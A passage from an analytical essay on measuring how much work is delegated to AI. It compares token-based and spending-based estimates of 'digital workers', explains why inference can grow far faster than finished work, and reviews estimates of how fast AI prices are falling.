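| Share of full speed that chips reach | 5–30% | 6-fold |
| FLOP per token | 100–600 billion | 6-fold |
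| Tokens per working day, METR's tasks | 0.8–8 million | 10-fold |
| Tokens per working day, both methods | 0.24–8 million | 33-fold |

The number of messages can be used to check the hardware inputs. For example, if Epoch AI had badly misjudged the size of GPT-5, its two estimates of *T* would probably have disagreed. The two estimates of *D* disagree, and there is no third measurement to show which is more accurate.

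*D* also depends on which tokens count. Milkweed's *Compute as People* quotes figures for RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering problems on which agents read an average of about 29 million tokens and wrote 499,000 in each eight-hour run. The output figure matches the 500,000 tokens behind the first section's estimate of 20 million AI researchers. If a working day takes 500,000 tokens, OpenAI's 19 trillion would match 38 million workers, but only about 640,000 if input is also counted and a day takes 29.5 million.

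Either definition can work if *T* and *D* both use it, but Epoch AI's estimate seems to mix them. Its hardware method covers every token the chips process, both input and output. But it calculates the cost of METR's tasks at the price of output tokens, which suggests that its figures for *D* leave out input. If GPT-5 processed eight input tokens for each output token, about 2.1 trillion of the 19 trillion tokens were output, and the median would fall from 7 million workers to about 800,000. That is still within the published interval, which is very wide.

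### The same sum with a 2026 volume

Google processed about 105 trillion tokens a day in May 2026, or 3.2 quadrillion a month according to The New Indian Express' *Google to spend $190 billion on AI infrastructure as demand outpaces supply*. The table shows the daily volume divided by each value of *D*, first as it stands and then assuming that one token in nine is output.

| Tokens for one working day | Workers, if all tokens count | Workers, if only output counts |
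|---|---|---|
| 240,000 (thinking speed) | 440 million | 49 million |
| 800,000 (METR's tasks, low) | 130 million | 15 million |
| 2.7 million (implied by the median) | 39 million | 4.3 million |
| 8 million (METR's tasks, high) | 13 million | 1.5 million |

The same volume could therefore represent the work of 1.5 million workers or 440 million. The right-hand column is probably better, because the values of *D* seem to cover only output. Even those numbers are too high as a measure of work, since few people would have paid someone to write Google's search summaries. The calculation also applies GPT-5's token use in 2025 to Google's models in 2026, which may need more or fewer tokens for the same task.

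API traffic is closer to work because it comes from software that developers and businesses have built. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, puts Google's API traffic at nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026, 40 percent more than three months earlier. At 2.7 million tokens per working day, the daily total of about 46 trillion would match 17 million workers if all of the tokens were output, and about 2 million if one in nine were output tokens. With *D* fixed, the formula would also give a 40 percent larger workforce after three months, which would be right only if tokens per task had stayed the same.

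### Dividing by a brain

An older method, which doesn't use tokens, divides a company's computing power by that of a human brain. Researchers often put the brain's computing power at about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. At that rate, a brain would perform 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, so OpenAI's 10²⁵ FLOP a day would match about 116,000 brains, which Epoch AI rounds to roughly 100,000.

Epoch AI describes 100,000 as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its median of 7 million is only about 70 times larger. A median of about 50 million would fit both the factor of 500 and the "tens of millions" in the subtitle. Both phrases may be left over from an earlier version of the calculation that had a higher median, but this is a guess.

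The two methods also use different working days, 24 hours for the brain in this calculation and eight hours for the worker in Epoch AI's. Over eight hours a brain would perform 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which raises the brain-based count to about 350,000 people and cuts the gap to a factor of 20. The rest of the gap exists because the methods use different amounts of computation for a day's work. If 10²⁵ FLOP do the work of 7 million people, each person's day takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a twentieth of the brain's eight-hour figure.

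This doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 20 times as efficient as a brain, because a brain also sees, moves a body and learns, while METR's tasks are software work that models can do. The 10¹⁵ figure is also uncertain, and if the true number were 10¹⁴, the gap would shrink to a factor of two. The brain method is convenient because it needs no estimate of model size or tokens per task. But it is seriously flawed as a measure of delegation, because a fleet of chips would get the same score whether it ran an excellent model or a useless one.

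### Other published counts

Two other estimates, 8 million and 6.8 million, are close to Epoch AI's 7 million, but they cover the whole world. Milkweed's estimate of 8 million is based on prices. In METR's study, about $80 of API use matched 13 hours of human labor, or roughly $6 an hour, half the hourly price of an H100 from Amazon's cloud service. An hour of expert work would therefore take half an hour on one H100. Nvidia's installed chips came to about 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, so they could do the work of 8 million people at any moment, about 1 percent of the world's knowledge workers.

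This result depends on the chip's rental price. If an H100 cost $3 an hour, the same $6 would buy two hours on the chip, and the count would fall to 2 million even though the models and their work were the same. Milkweed also treats the price of API use as the cost of the computation, so any profit in the price would make the count too low.

The 6.8 million is from 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, which defines a digital employee as an agent that writes 100 tokens a second for 40 hours a week. That is 2.9 million tokens in an eight-hour day, close to the 2.7 million implied by Epoch AI's median. The agreement is probably accidental, because the rate of 100 tokens a second is based on how fast leading agents write rather than how much work they finish. The calculation starts with 3.6 million H200-equivalents for inference (the H200 is an H100 with more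 and faster memory) and assumes that eight chips together can support 15 such agents at once.

01.me also calculates that the AI industry's revenue, about $90 billion a year, would pay for 5 to 9 million digital employees, and treats the similarity to its chip-based estimate as confirmation. But the revenue estimate is based on 160 hours of work a month per agent, while the chip estimate counts the agents running at any moment. Unless all the agents work at the same times, the same chips could serve several groups of them in turn, and the two estimates would no longer agree.

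A fairer comparison adjusts for the size of each fleet. The last column of the table assumes that machines run around the clock and that one worker equivalent is eight hours of work a day. These assumptions triple every count except Epoch AI's, which already uses an eight-hour day.

| Count | Published result | Chips assumed | Worker equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, OpenAI only | 7 million | 480,000 H100-equivalents | 15 |
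| Brain method, OpenAI only | 100,000 | 480,000 H100-equivalents | 0.7 |
| Milkweed, world | 8 million | 4 million H100-equivalents | 6 |
| 01.me, world | 6.8 million | 3.6 million H200-equivalents | 6 |

Epoch AI's estimate of workers per chip is therefore more than twice as high as either of the other two. If each chip in Milkweed's count matched 15 workers, the world total would be equivalent to about 60 million workers.

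These counts treat all tokens as equally useful, however fast they arrive. Dean (2025) considers speed separately in *Compute Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 scenario, and calculates from memory bandwidth instead of FLOP. In his example, 1,000 specialized chips could run either 440,000 copies of a 10-trillion-parameter model at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350. The slow copies together write about 15 times as many tokens, so the formula would give 15 times as many workers. But each fast copy finishes in a day what would take a slow one a month, so the fast copies could be more useful on a project whose steps must be done in order. Dean projected that in early 2027 the leading company would use 6 percent of its compute to run 300,000 copies at about 20 times human thinking speed. That would match 6 million people thinking without a break, but the projection depends on the scenario's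 rapid progress and on chips that did not exist when he wrote.

Companies can also count the hours that agents run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that by mid-August the company's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor, including the time of agents started by other agents. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that 3.1 workdays are 24.8 hours of running time, which several agents can accumulate in parallel. Although the figure measures running time, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described the agents as producing "more than three days of research output" for each human day.

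Running time is a poor measure of output. If OpenAI made its model twice as fast, the agents would finish the same tasks in half the time, and the reported 3.1 workdays would drop to about 1.5. The agents' results also depend on human labor. Over the previous six months, researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to lag behind such metrics.

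### Tasks that AI can't do

All these counts cover only tasks that AI can already do, which readers of a headline about 7 million digital workers may easily forget. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI could not have done the jobs of 7 million employees in 2025, because most jobs include tasks that GPT-5 would have failed at however many tokens it used.

Suppose an insurance office has 40 claims handlers who each spend a quarter of their time writing letters. If AI takes over the letters, it does the work of ten people. The office might keep all 40 handlers and have them investigate more claims, so that it depends on its staff as much as before. Or it might dismiss ten and divide the remaining work among the other 30. Both cases count as ten worker equivalents, but the argument from dependence is about the second, where the office needs fewer people.

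Epoch AI replies that the figure will become more directly meaningful as AI can do a wider range of tasks, and that it would then be at least a lower bound on AI's economic impact, since AI will also do things that no person could. This argument has some merit, because if AI could handle nearly everything in a claims handler's job, ten worker equivalents would be much more likely to mean ten jobs. Employers would also have a strong reason to switch. Epoch AI estimates that an hour's debugging costs $50 to $100 when a software engineer does it and $1 to $10 with GPT-5.

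The reply is less convincing about the number itself. The tasks that AI learns to do later will often be harder and have their own token requirements, so analysts would have to measure *D* again and recalculate the 7 million each time the range of tasks widened. The 7 million is also not clearly a lower bound. The formula divides all of a company's tokens, including those spent on recipes, idle conversation and failed attempts, by the number needed for a day's work. The result is the amount of work the tokens could do if all of them went into useful tasks, which is closer to an upper limit on the work actually done.

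Additional digital workers may also contribute less than the first ones. OpenAI observes that as automation advances, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of its researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. In the insurance office, adding the equivalent of ten more letter writers would achieve very little if claims couldn't proceed until someone had inspected the flooded houses.

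The kind of work also matters. OpenAI's seven million digital workers would be more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but a very small fraction of the world's working population. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI laboratories have a combined staff of around 10,000. If OpenAI's digital workers could all do AI research, they would outnumber those people 700 to one, but a worldwide total would be the same if they were all answering customers' emails.

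## Why can inference grow much faster than the work it does?

Estimates of digital workers assume that a day's work takes a fixed number of tokens. In software development, where nearly all the measurements come from, that number seems to have risen steeply since 2025. Total inference compute, *I*, is a product:

$$I = n \times \frac{k}{p} \times f$$

Here *n* is the number of finished tasks, *k* the tokens used in one attempt, *p* the share of attempts that succeed, and *f* the FLOP per token. If failed attempts use as many tokens as successful ones, *k* / *p* is the number of tokens per finished task. Only *n* measures the work done. If *k* triples and *p* falls from 90 to 60 percent, compute rises 4.5-fold for the same number of finished tasks.

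### Why a task comes to use more tokens

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the chatbot in the boiler example wrote 4,500 tokens of reasoning before its 500-token comparison, its output would rise tenfold, and the total it processed would rise from 3,500 tokens to 8,000. The household would still get one comparison, though perhaps a better one.

Rereading adds far more. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents based on eight models on 500 real software problems, four times each. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens per task as a chat about code, and 3,500 times as many as a reasoning problem answered in one go. Most of these were input tokens, which pile up with every step, as in the boiler example. Fixing a bug is a bigger job than answering a question, but not 1,200 times bigger. If the chat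 saved a developer five minutes, a fix that did 1,200 times as much work would save 100 hours, but experts judged that only three of the 500 problems would take a professional more than four hours.

A small shift from chatbots to agents can therefore greatly increase total token use. If an agent task of this kind replaced one in every 1,000 coding chats, the tokens used for all 1,000 would more than double.

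Jellyfish, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams, found a similar pattern among its customers in the first half of 2026. Cached text that agents reread made up 96 percent of all tokens, and the code they wrote made up 0.4 percent. From early March, the weekly volume of reread text grew by 49 percent, while that of new text from users fell by 29 percent.

Using several agents on one job multiplies the number of tokens read, since each agent may have to go through the same files. Jellyfish reports that tokens per user rose by 648 percent, or about 7.5-fold, after a coding tool first offered built-in teams of agents in August 2025. They rose another 25 to 50 percent after each later release, for a total increase of about eighteen-fold. These are before-and-after comparisons, so they may also reflect better models or users getting used to the tools. Token use could still grow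 much further, because 84 percent of active users never ran more than two agents at once.

Outsiders can't easily tell how many jobs this activity represents. Microsoft points out that the software that companies use to limit AI spending usually receives separate requests, with nothing to show that they belong to the same run. A thousand requests might come from a thousand questions or from one agent working for an afternoon.

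Failed attempts can use more tokens than successful ones. In the study by Bai and colleagues, all eight models solved the same 230 problems and all eight failed on another 100. They generally used more tokens on the problems they failed. GPT-5 used less than half a million more, while Kimi K2, an open-weight model, used about 2 million more. Bai and colleagues suggest that models have no reliable way to recognize a hopeless task and stop. In the attempts that used the most tokens, the agents kept opening and editing the same files. Success rates rose a little between the attempt that used the fewest tokens on a problem and the one that used the next fewest, then leveled off.

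Some of the variation in tokens per task is random. When an agent attempted the same problem four times, its highest token count was on average about twice its lowest, and up to 30 times as high in extreme cases. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), which varied the instructions for problems from the same collection, found a smaller spread of 1.34-fold between identical runs, and better instructions did not reduce it. This variation averages out over millions of tasks, so it has little effect on a national total, unlike a steady rise in tokens per task.

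A change in the kind of work also affects the ratio of inference to work, because the number of tokens a task uses is only loosely related to the time a person would need for it. Bai and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.32 between the two, where 1 is perfect agreement. About 7 percent of the problems that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem they expected to take over an hour.

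A national token count can also rise without any more work being done if the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, changes. Anthropic introduced a new tokenizer between versions 4.6 and 4.7 of its Opus model. The price per token stayed the same, but Jellyfish found that an identical workload cost 40 percent more on the newer version because the same text became more tokens. In customers' everyday use, the increase was 15 to 21 percent.

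### What pushes the other way

Models also differ in how many tokens they need for the same job. Kimi K2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5, and they used more even on the problems every model solved. Kimi K2 had the lowest success rate of the eight models, so a company that switched from it to GPT-5 would probably have finished more work with fewer tokens.

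OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved the best score on an index of coding agents with 54 percent fewer output tokens than a leading competitor. OpenAI is comparing its own product with a single rival, and the figure leaves out input tokens, which make up most of what coding agents process. Still, if all the competitor's users switched, they could do the same work with about half the output tokens.

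The computation needed for each token can fall too. Kimi K2.6 uses about 3 percent of its parameters for each token, which reduces the computation from 2 trillion FLOP per token to 64 billion. Companies can also send routine work to a smaller model, and OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 in three versions partly for this purpose. But savings in tokens or FLOP may also make AI cheap enough for people to use it on more tasks, and total compute could then rise anyway.

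### Ten times the tokens, twice the tasks

Suppose an insurance office uses an agent to summarize claims. In January the agent reads only the claim form. By December it reads the whole file and handles harder claims, on which it fails more often, and a second agent checks its work.

| | January | December |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries finished per day | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Tokens per attempt | 90,000 | 300,000 |
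| Share of attempts that succeed | 90% | 60% |
| Attempts per day | 1,111 | 3,333 |
| Tokens per finished summary | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Tokens per day | 100 million | 1 billion |

If a person needs 15 minutes to write a summary, the agent did 250 hours of work a day in January, equivalent to about 31 people working eight hours each. In December it did the work of 63 people. An analyst who measured the tokens used per person-day of work in January and still used that figure in December would report about 310 people, five times the actual number.

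Counting summaries may understate the increase, because the additional claims are harder. If each additional claim would take a person half an hour, the work has tripled, to the equivalent of 94 people. The growth in tokens still exaggerates the growth in work more than threefold.

Now suppose the office also switched during the year to a model that uses a tenth as many parameters per token. It then uses the same compute, measured in FLOP, in December as in January, although it processes ten times as many tokens and produces twice as many summaries.

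### OpenAI's researchers

Few organizations have published figures on both inference and work for the same group of people, and the most detailed come from OpenAI. By mid-August 2026, the median member of its research organization was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. Tunguz, an investor who writes about technology companies, puts the figure for late March at $14, implying a rise of more than 40-fold in under five months. Willison (2026) describes a chart on which the median was near zero in February, reached about $150 in June, stayed there into July and then rose sharply. He guesses that the last rise came when staff gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

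A more expensive model can raise spending without any extra use, but token use has grown as well. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the median active user in the research department generated 56 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. Over the same period, the increase was 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in legal.

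The measure closest to work is agent running time, which by mid-August had reached 3.1 workdays for each human workday, up from less than one before June. Tunguz concludes that a 40-fold surge in spending bought three times the work-hours, but this compares the growth in spending with the ratio of agent time to human time in August. The growth in running time depends on the ratio in March, which OpenAI has not given. If agents ran for half as long as people worked that month, running time grew about sixfold by mid-August, but if they ran for a twentieth as long, it grew 62-fold, faster than spending.

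Even with a figure for March, dividing one growth rate by the other would be a mistake, because the spending figure is a median and the running time is a total. Heavy users can raise a total substantially while barely changing the median. Researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day in August, so the top tenth alone added at least $700 to the average per person, which is more than the $600 OpenAI gives as a minimum for the median.

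In a hypothetical group of 100 researchers, ten enthusiasts each use $3,000 of inference a day in March, and the other 90 each use $14. By August, the enthusiasts each use $7,000 a day and the others $600. The median has risen 43-fold, but the group's total has risen only fourfold, from about $31,000 to $124,000. OpenAI's actual distribution in March may have been very different, but a rising median can reflect latecomers catching up as well as growth in total use.

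It is harder still to say how much more research was getting done. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025, but the computing power available for experiments had also grown a lot. Agents succeeded more often in July than in January on most sizes of task. There is also some evidence that they replaced human work. Researchers now post fewer requests for technical help, which colleagues used to answer, on an internal channel, and one team stopped holding regular help sessions because attendance fell. However, the spending figures don't separate work that people used to do from work that nobody would have done before.

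### Output at other companies

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI within a year. The measure of output was pull requests, which are packages of changes to a program that developers submit for review. The average active developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

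Spending grew much faster. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly bill for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer, about 20-fold. Pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold, so spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. This probably overstates the change, because in July many developers still used a different tool, Cursor, whose costs are not in the figures. The company dropped Cursor in February 2026, so part of the increase reflects a switch between suppliers. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so counting pull requests understates the growth in submitted code. Measured in lines of code, the estimated gain was about 2.2-fold, still far less than the increase in spending.

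AI may not have caused the whole increase in output. He et al. compared developers only with coworkers in the same month, which removes the effect of company-wide changes. From this comparison, their main estimate was that AI increased output 1.46-fold. They treat the exact size of the effect as uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

Some of the extra inference went into checking the output of other inference. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review, and the company met much of the demand with AI reviewers. The share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from about 19 percent to 84 percent. An automated review uses tokens even when it finds nothing to change.

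Output gains also shrink between writing code and releasing it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined records of AI use with the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Autocomplete tools raised the number of changes that developers saved by 40 percent. The cumulative effect reached 140 percent with agents that work interactively and 180 percent with agents that work on their own. But the number of projects rose by only 50 percent and releases by 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's summary of the study. App stores had moderately more new apps, but total app use did not rise.

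Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to steps that still depend on people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. The standard formula for output *Y* with that elasticity, if AI effort *A* and human effort *H* have equal weight, is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

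If AI and human effort both start at 1, doubling AI effort while human effort stays the same raises output by 21 percent. Multiplying AI effort by ten instead raises output by 26 percent, and adding even more would have no noticeable effect unless people also did more. These figures assume that AI and human effort have equal weights, and a larger weight for AI would raise the limit on output. In either case, inference could keep growing long after it stopped adding much to output.

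Developers who use the most tokens also use more of them for each piece of finished work. The median developer uses about 7 million tokens per pull request and the top tenth about 69 million, according to Jellyfish's *Is “tokenmaxxing” cost effective?* (2026). Those heavy users complete about twice as many pull requests, so they use roughly 20 times as many tokens in total. They may also take on harder problems, or build prototypes that never become pull requests, so these figures don't prove that the extra tokens were wasted. Jellyfish sells tools for managing AI costs, so it benefits if customers worry about those costs, but He and colleagues, who don't work for the company they studied, also found costs rising much faster than output.

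### Tokens for show

Some growth in inference is unrelated to any task. "Tokenmaxxing" means using as many tokens as possible because an employer or colleagues treat high use as a sign of productivity. Fortune (2026) reported that a Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics," which tracked the staff's token use and gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend." According to The Decoder, some people left agents running for hours to improve their numbers. Epoch AI appears to have used the leaderboard's total as the Meta figure from which it extrapolated to the world's software engineers, so its estimate may include a lot of unnecessary use.

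Amazon wanted more than 80 percent of its developers to use AI every week, and it began ranking employees by token use in 2026. Staff responded by running an internal AI tool on trivial tasks, according to a Financial Times report that Fortune summarized. Officially the rankings didn't affect performance reviews, but one employee said that managers looked at them and that this created "perverse incentives," according to The Decoder. *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, describes developers at Microsoft and Salesforce who also deliberately inflated their token use. Some executives encouraged heavy use. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that process tokens, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens.

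There seems to be no public estimate of how many tokens people have wasted in this way. Fortune also quotes a critic who claims that spending on the practice exploded and then collapsed within a month, but he is arguing against it and gives no figures. If he is right, anyone using total inference to measure delegation in those months would have concluded that it surged and then fell back, even though people did much the same work throughout.

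Padding may itself make people more dependent on AI. Gravestein, in *The Great Offloading*, worries that employees under pressure to use AI as much as possible will lose the expertise they were hired for. An office could then come to depend on AI partly because its staff had used it to look productive. This is a prediction, and the leaderboards can't test it because they record how much people use AI, not what they can still do without it.

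People can manipulate any measure that becomes a target, but token counts are unusually easy to inflate. He and colleagues looked for manipulation at the company that had set a target for pull requests, and found little sign of it. Developers had not split their work into smaller pieces, new features and bug fixes had increased at least as fast as routine maintenance, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. A developer who wants to inflate a count of pull requests has to produce changes that could pass a review, whereas leaving an agent running overnight is enough to inflate a token count. If a government set a target for national inference, companies could meet it by leaving agents running too.

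Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, recommends that companies count successful tasks instead, even though her company sells tokens. In the scorecard article, she proposes dividing the full cost of a type of work, including failed attempts and the time people spend on review, by the number of results that meet a set standard, such as contracts reviewed accurately or code changes that pass their tests. This would capture most of the drift in tokens per task. But each company would set its own standard for success, and a company that wanted to look productive could set a low one.

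## Is money spent on inference a better measure than volume?

Spending is probably better than a token count for comparing different uses of AI at one date, because it gives more weight to tokens that somebody found worth paying for. It is worse for tracking growth over several years, because AI prices can fall so fast that the amount of work multiplies while spending barely changes.

### What prices add

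To measure spending, an analyst multiplies the number of tokens of each kind by their price and adds up the results:

$$E = \sum_i p_i T_i$$

Here *i* is one kind of token, such as a particular model's output, *T* is the number sold in a year, and *p* is the price.

The argument for weighting tokens by price is that buyers can choose among models. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) compares models as the basis for data analysis agents. Their list prices per million tokens ranged from $0.06 to $10 for input and from $0.40 to $50 for output. The same basic agent cost $8.46 per task with GPT-6 Astra and $0.055, about 150 times less, with GLM, a Chinese model. A company that could get equally good results from GLM would have little reason to buy Astra, so Astra's buyers presumably expect better results, a difference that a token count leaves out.

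Prices also give less weight to rereading, which accounts for most of the tokens that coding agents process. In the runs with little reasoning in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, cached input, the text that agents reread, made up 90 percent of the tokens but only 27 percent of the cost. Output made up less than 4 percent of the tokens and 54 percent of the cost. If the agents reread twice as much text and nothing else changed, the token count would rise by 90 percent and spending by 27 percent, so spending would still overstate the growth in work, but by much less.

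Google's search summaries would also nearly disappear from a measure of what users spend, since people who search pay nothing for them. That seems right, because many of these people didn't ask for a summary.

Spending on inference can also be compared with wages. Estimating the number of digital workers requires a figure for the tokens in a working day, and that figure could be wrong by a factor of 30. An office that spends $5,000 a month on AI and $200,000 on salaries can compare the two without it.

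### What else affects the price

The weights depend on each seller's price list, and different lists can rank the same tasks differently. *Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (2026) proves that the ratio between input and output prices can determine which of two tasks costs more. Suppose one task needs 100,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and another needs 20,000 and 10,000. If output costs five times as much as input, the first task is 50 percent more expensive. If output costs ten times as much, the second is slightly more expensive. A company could therefore reverse the ranking by changing its prices, even if the tasks stayed the same.

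Spending more may also achieve very little. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026), which tests language models as robot controllers, reports token counts alongside costs because list prices don't track capability. More reasoning raised the success rates of two Anthropic models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, by 14.6 and 17.2 percentage points, for about $0.90 more per attempt. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had little room to improve, and an extra $1.30 raised its success rate by 2.3 points.

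Competition can lower prices without changing the amount of work done. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their prices within six weeks in 2026. If an insurance office's AI supplier halves its price to match a rival, the office spends half as much on AI to process the same number of claims. A chip shortage could instead raise the office's spending for the same work.

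Companies may also sell below cost to attract customers. *The Drugs Are Taking Hold* (dshr, 2025), an opinion piece on a blog, compares AI companies to drug dealers who give away the first dose and raise the price later. The concern is reasonable. If AI companies raise prices to cover their costs, spending will grow without any increase in delegation, and might grow even as some customers leave.

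Under a flat-rate subscription, spending stays the same however much inference the customer uses within the plan's limits. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026) describes a system of coding agents that maintains two software products. The system runs on flat-rate plans, mainly one that costs $200 a month, and its total bill is $305 to $405 a month however many rounds of work the agents complete within those plans' limits. When an AI company uses its own models, there is no sale, so any spending figure depends on how the company chooses to value that use. OpenAI values its researchers' use at the prices it charges customers.

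### How fast prices are falling

Economists usually correct for changing prices by dividing the growth in spending by the change in price for a product of constant quality, which gives the growth in volume. This is difficult for AI because published estimates of that price change range from less than twofold to several hundredfold a year.

Epoch AI's estimates, from early 2025, show the fastest fall in prices. For each of six benchmarks, Epoch AI picked a score that some model had reached, found the cheapest model that could match it at each date, and fitted a trend to the price per token. Matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.12 in December 2024, and the fitted trend was a fall of about 40-fold a year. Across all benchmarks and scores, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The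 median rose to 200-fold when Epoch AI used only prices from 2024 onward.

These estimates exclude reasoning models, which write many more tokens per answer and so can't be compared fairly on price per token. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) instead multiplied each model's price by the tokens it used on a whole benchmark. Among the best-value models, the cost of a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Gundlach and colleagues think their figure is lower than Epoch AI's partly because it includes the growth in tokens per answer. They also studied a later period and had almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

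Gundlach and colleagues then tried to separate the effects of technical progress and competition on prices. Competing companies can sell the same open-weight model, so none of them can charge much more than it costs to run. The researchers took the price trend for such models, removed the effect of falling hardware prices, and found a remaining decline of about 3-fold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. Closed models got cheaper somewhat faster than open ones, which they interpret as a sign of shrinking profit margins. Shrinking margins lower prices without changing how much computation a task needs.

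Epoch AI returned to the subject in September 2026 with a report by Emberson and Roodman, which also counts the tokens each model uses. They estimate that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*. The cost fell by an average of 66 percent a quarter just after a model first reached a score, and by 32 percent a quarter two years later. One explanation, which the report didn't test, is that the first company to reach a new level can charge more until competitors catch up. If so, spending on the newest models partly reflects how few companies can offer them.

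A much slower estimate comes from Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, a study by a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute. Zhu combined 4,605 benchmark scores into one capability score per model, then fitted a regression to list prices:

$$\log p = \alpha + \beta\theta + \delta_t$$

Here *p* is a model's price per token, *θ* its capability and *δ* the effect of the month *t*. The month effects measure how the price of a given level of capability changes over time. Between January 2025 and July 2026 that price fell by about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 59 percent. The average list price rose slightly, so the whole fall came from better models being released at prices close to those of the models they surpassed. An index that followed each model's own price would have shown a fall of only 7 percent a year.

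Even the 40 percent estimate is uncertain. Half of the total fall happened in two months of 2025, when cheap new models came on sale, and none happened between January and July 2026. Six of the benchmarks may have leaked into the models' training data. When Zhu removed them, the ranking of models stayed almost the same, but the estimated fall shrank to 29 percent a year, with an interval that included zero. Zhu also had only list prices, which exclude the discounts that large customers negotiate.

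The price per finished task is closest to what we need for measuring delegation, but it is also the least certain. Zhu reported a result for it in the first version of the paper, in August 2026, and withdrew it in the November revision. Of the three remaining estimates, one is a fall and two are rises, and all three intervals include zero. The interval for the first rise, for example, runs from a fall of almost half each year to a more than fourfold increase. The estimates are this uncertain mainly because the token counts come from a single measurement in July or August 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. If a model came to use more tokens per task over those months, the data can't show it.

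The next table gives the growth in volume that each estimate would imply if spending on AI doubled in a year.

| Estimate | Period | Annual fall in price | Implied growth in volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, per token, median | 2021 to early 2025 | 50-fold | 100-fold |
| Emberson and Roodman, per test question | 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold | 26-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, per benchmark run | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold | 10- to 20-fold |
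| Zhu, per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Zhu, per task | April 2025 to July 2026 | Not established | Unknown |

The estimates conflict partly because they measure different things. The first three track the cheapest or best-value models at a fixed score, while Zhu's covers the whole range of models on sale. But Zhu also tracked the cheapest models above each of two capability levels, and their prices fell by only 37 and 57 percent a year. Different periods and benchmarks probably account for much of the remaining gap.

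The faster rates are probably too high for actual spending, because few customers switch to the cheapest adequate model every month. Many move to the newest one, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models on benchmarks rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year as the models grew larger and reasoned at greater length. However, for 56 models sold through one online marketplace in 2025, Zhu found that giving more weight to heavily used models increased the quality-adjusted fall from 7-fold to about 22-fold a year, because usage there was concentrated where value was improving fastest.

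### If compute could do all the work

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) describes an economy in which spending on compute would be an excellent measure of how much work machines do. The paper assumes that computers can eventually do every kind of economically valuable work with a finite amount of compute, and that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit.

He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, doesn't. The number of people is limited, so any bottleneck left entirely to them would eventually hold back everything else, and it becomes worthwhile to automate it. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, output *Y* becomes

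$$Y = A\left(Q + \sum_s c_s H_s\right)$$

*Q* is the total supply of compute, and *A* is the output each unit produces. *H* is the number of people with skill *s*, and *c* is the compute needed to do one such person's work. Output is linear in compute and labor, so an extra worker adds as much output as *c* extra units of compute.

That also determines wages. Suppose a machine would need ten units of compute to do an accountant's job. Employing the accountant frees those ten units to produce 10*A* of output elsewhere, so a firm will pay up to 10*A*. If the accountant asks for more, the firm will use the machine. Wages therefore converge to the cost of the compute that would replace the worker.

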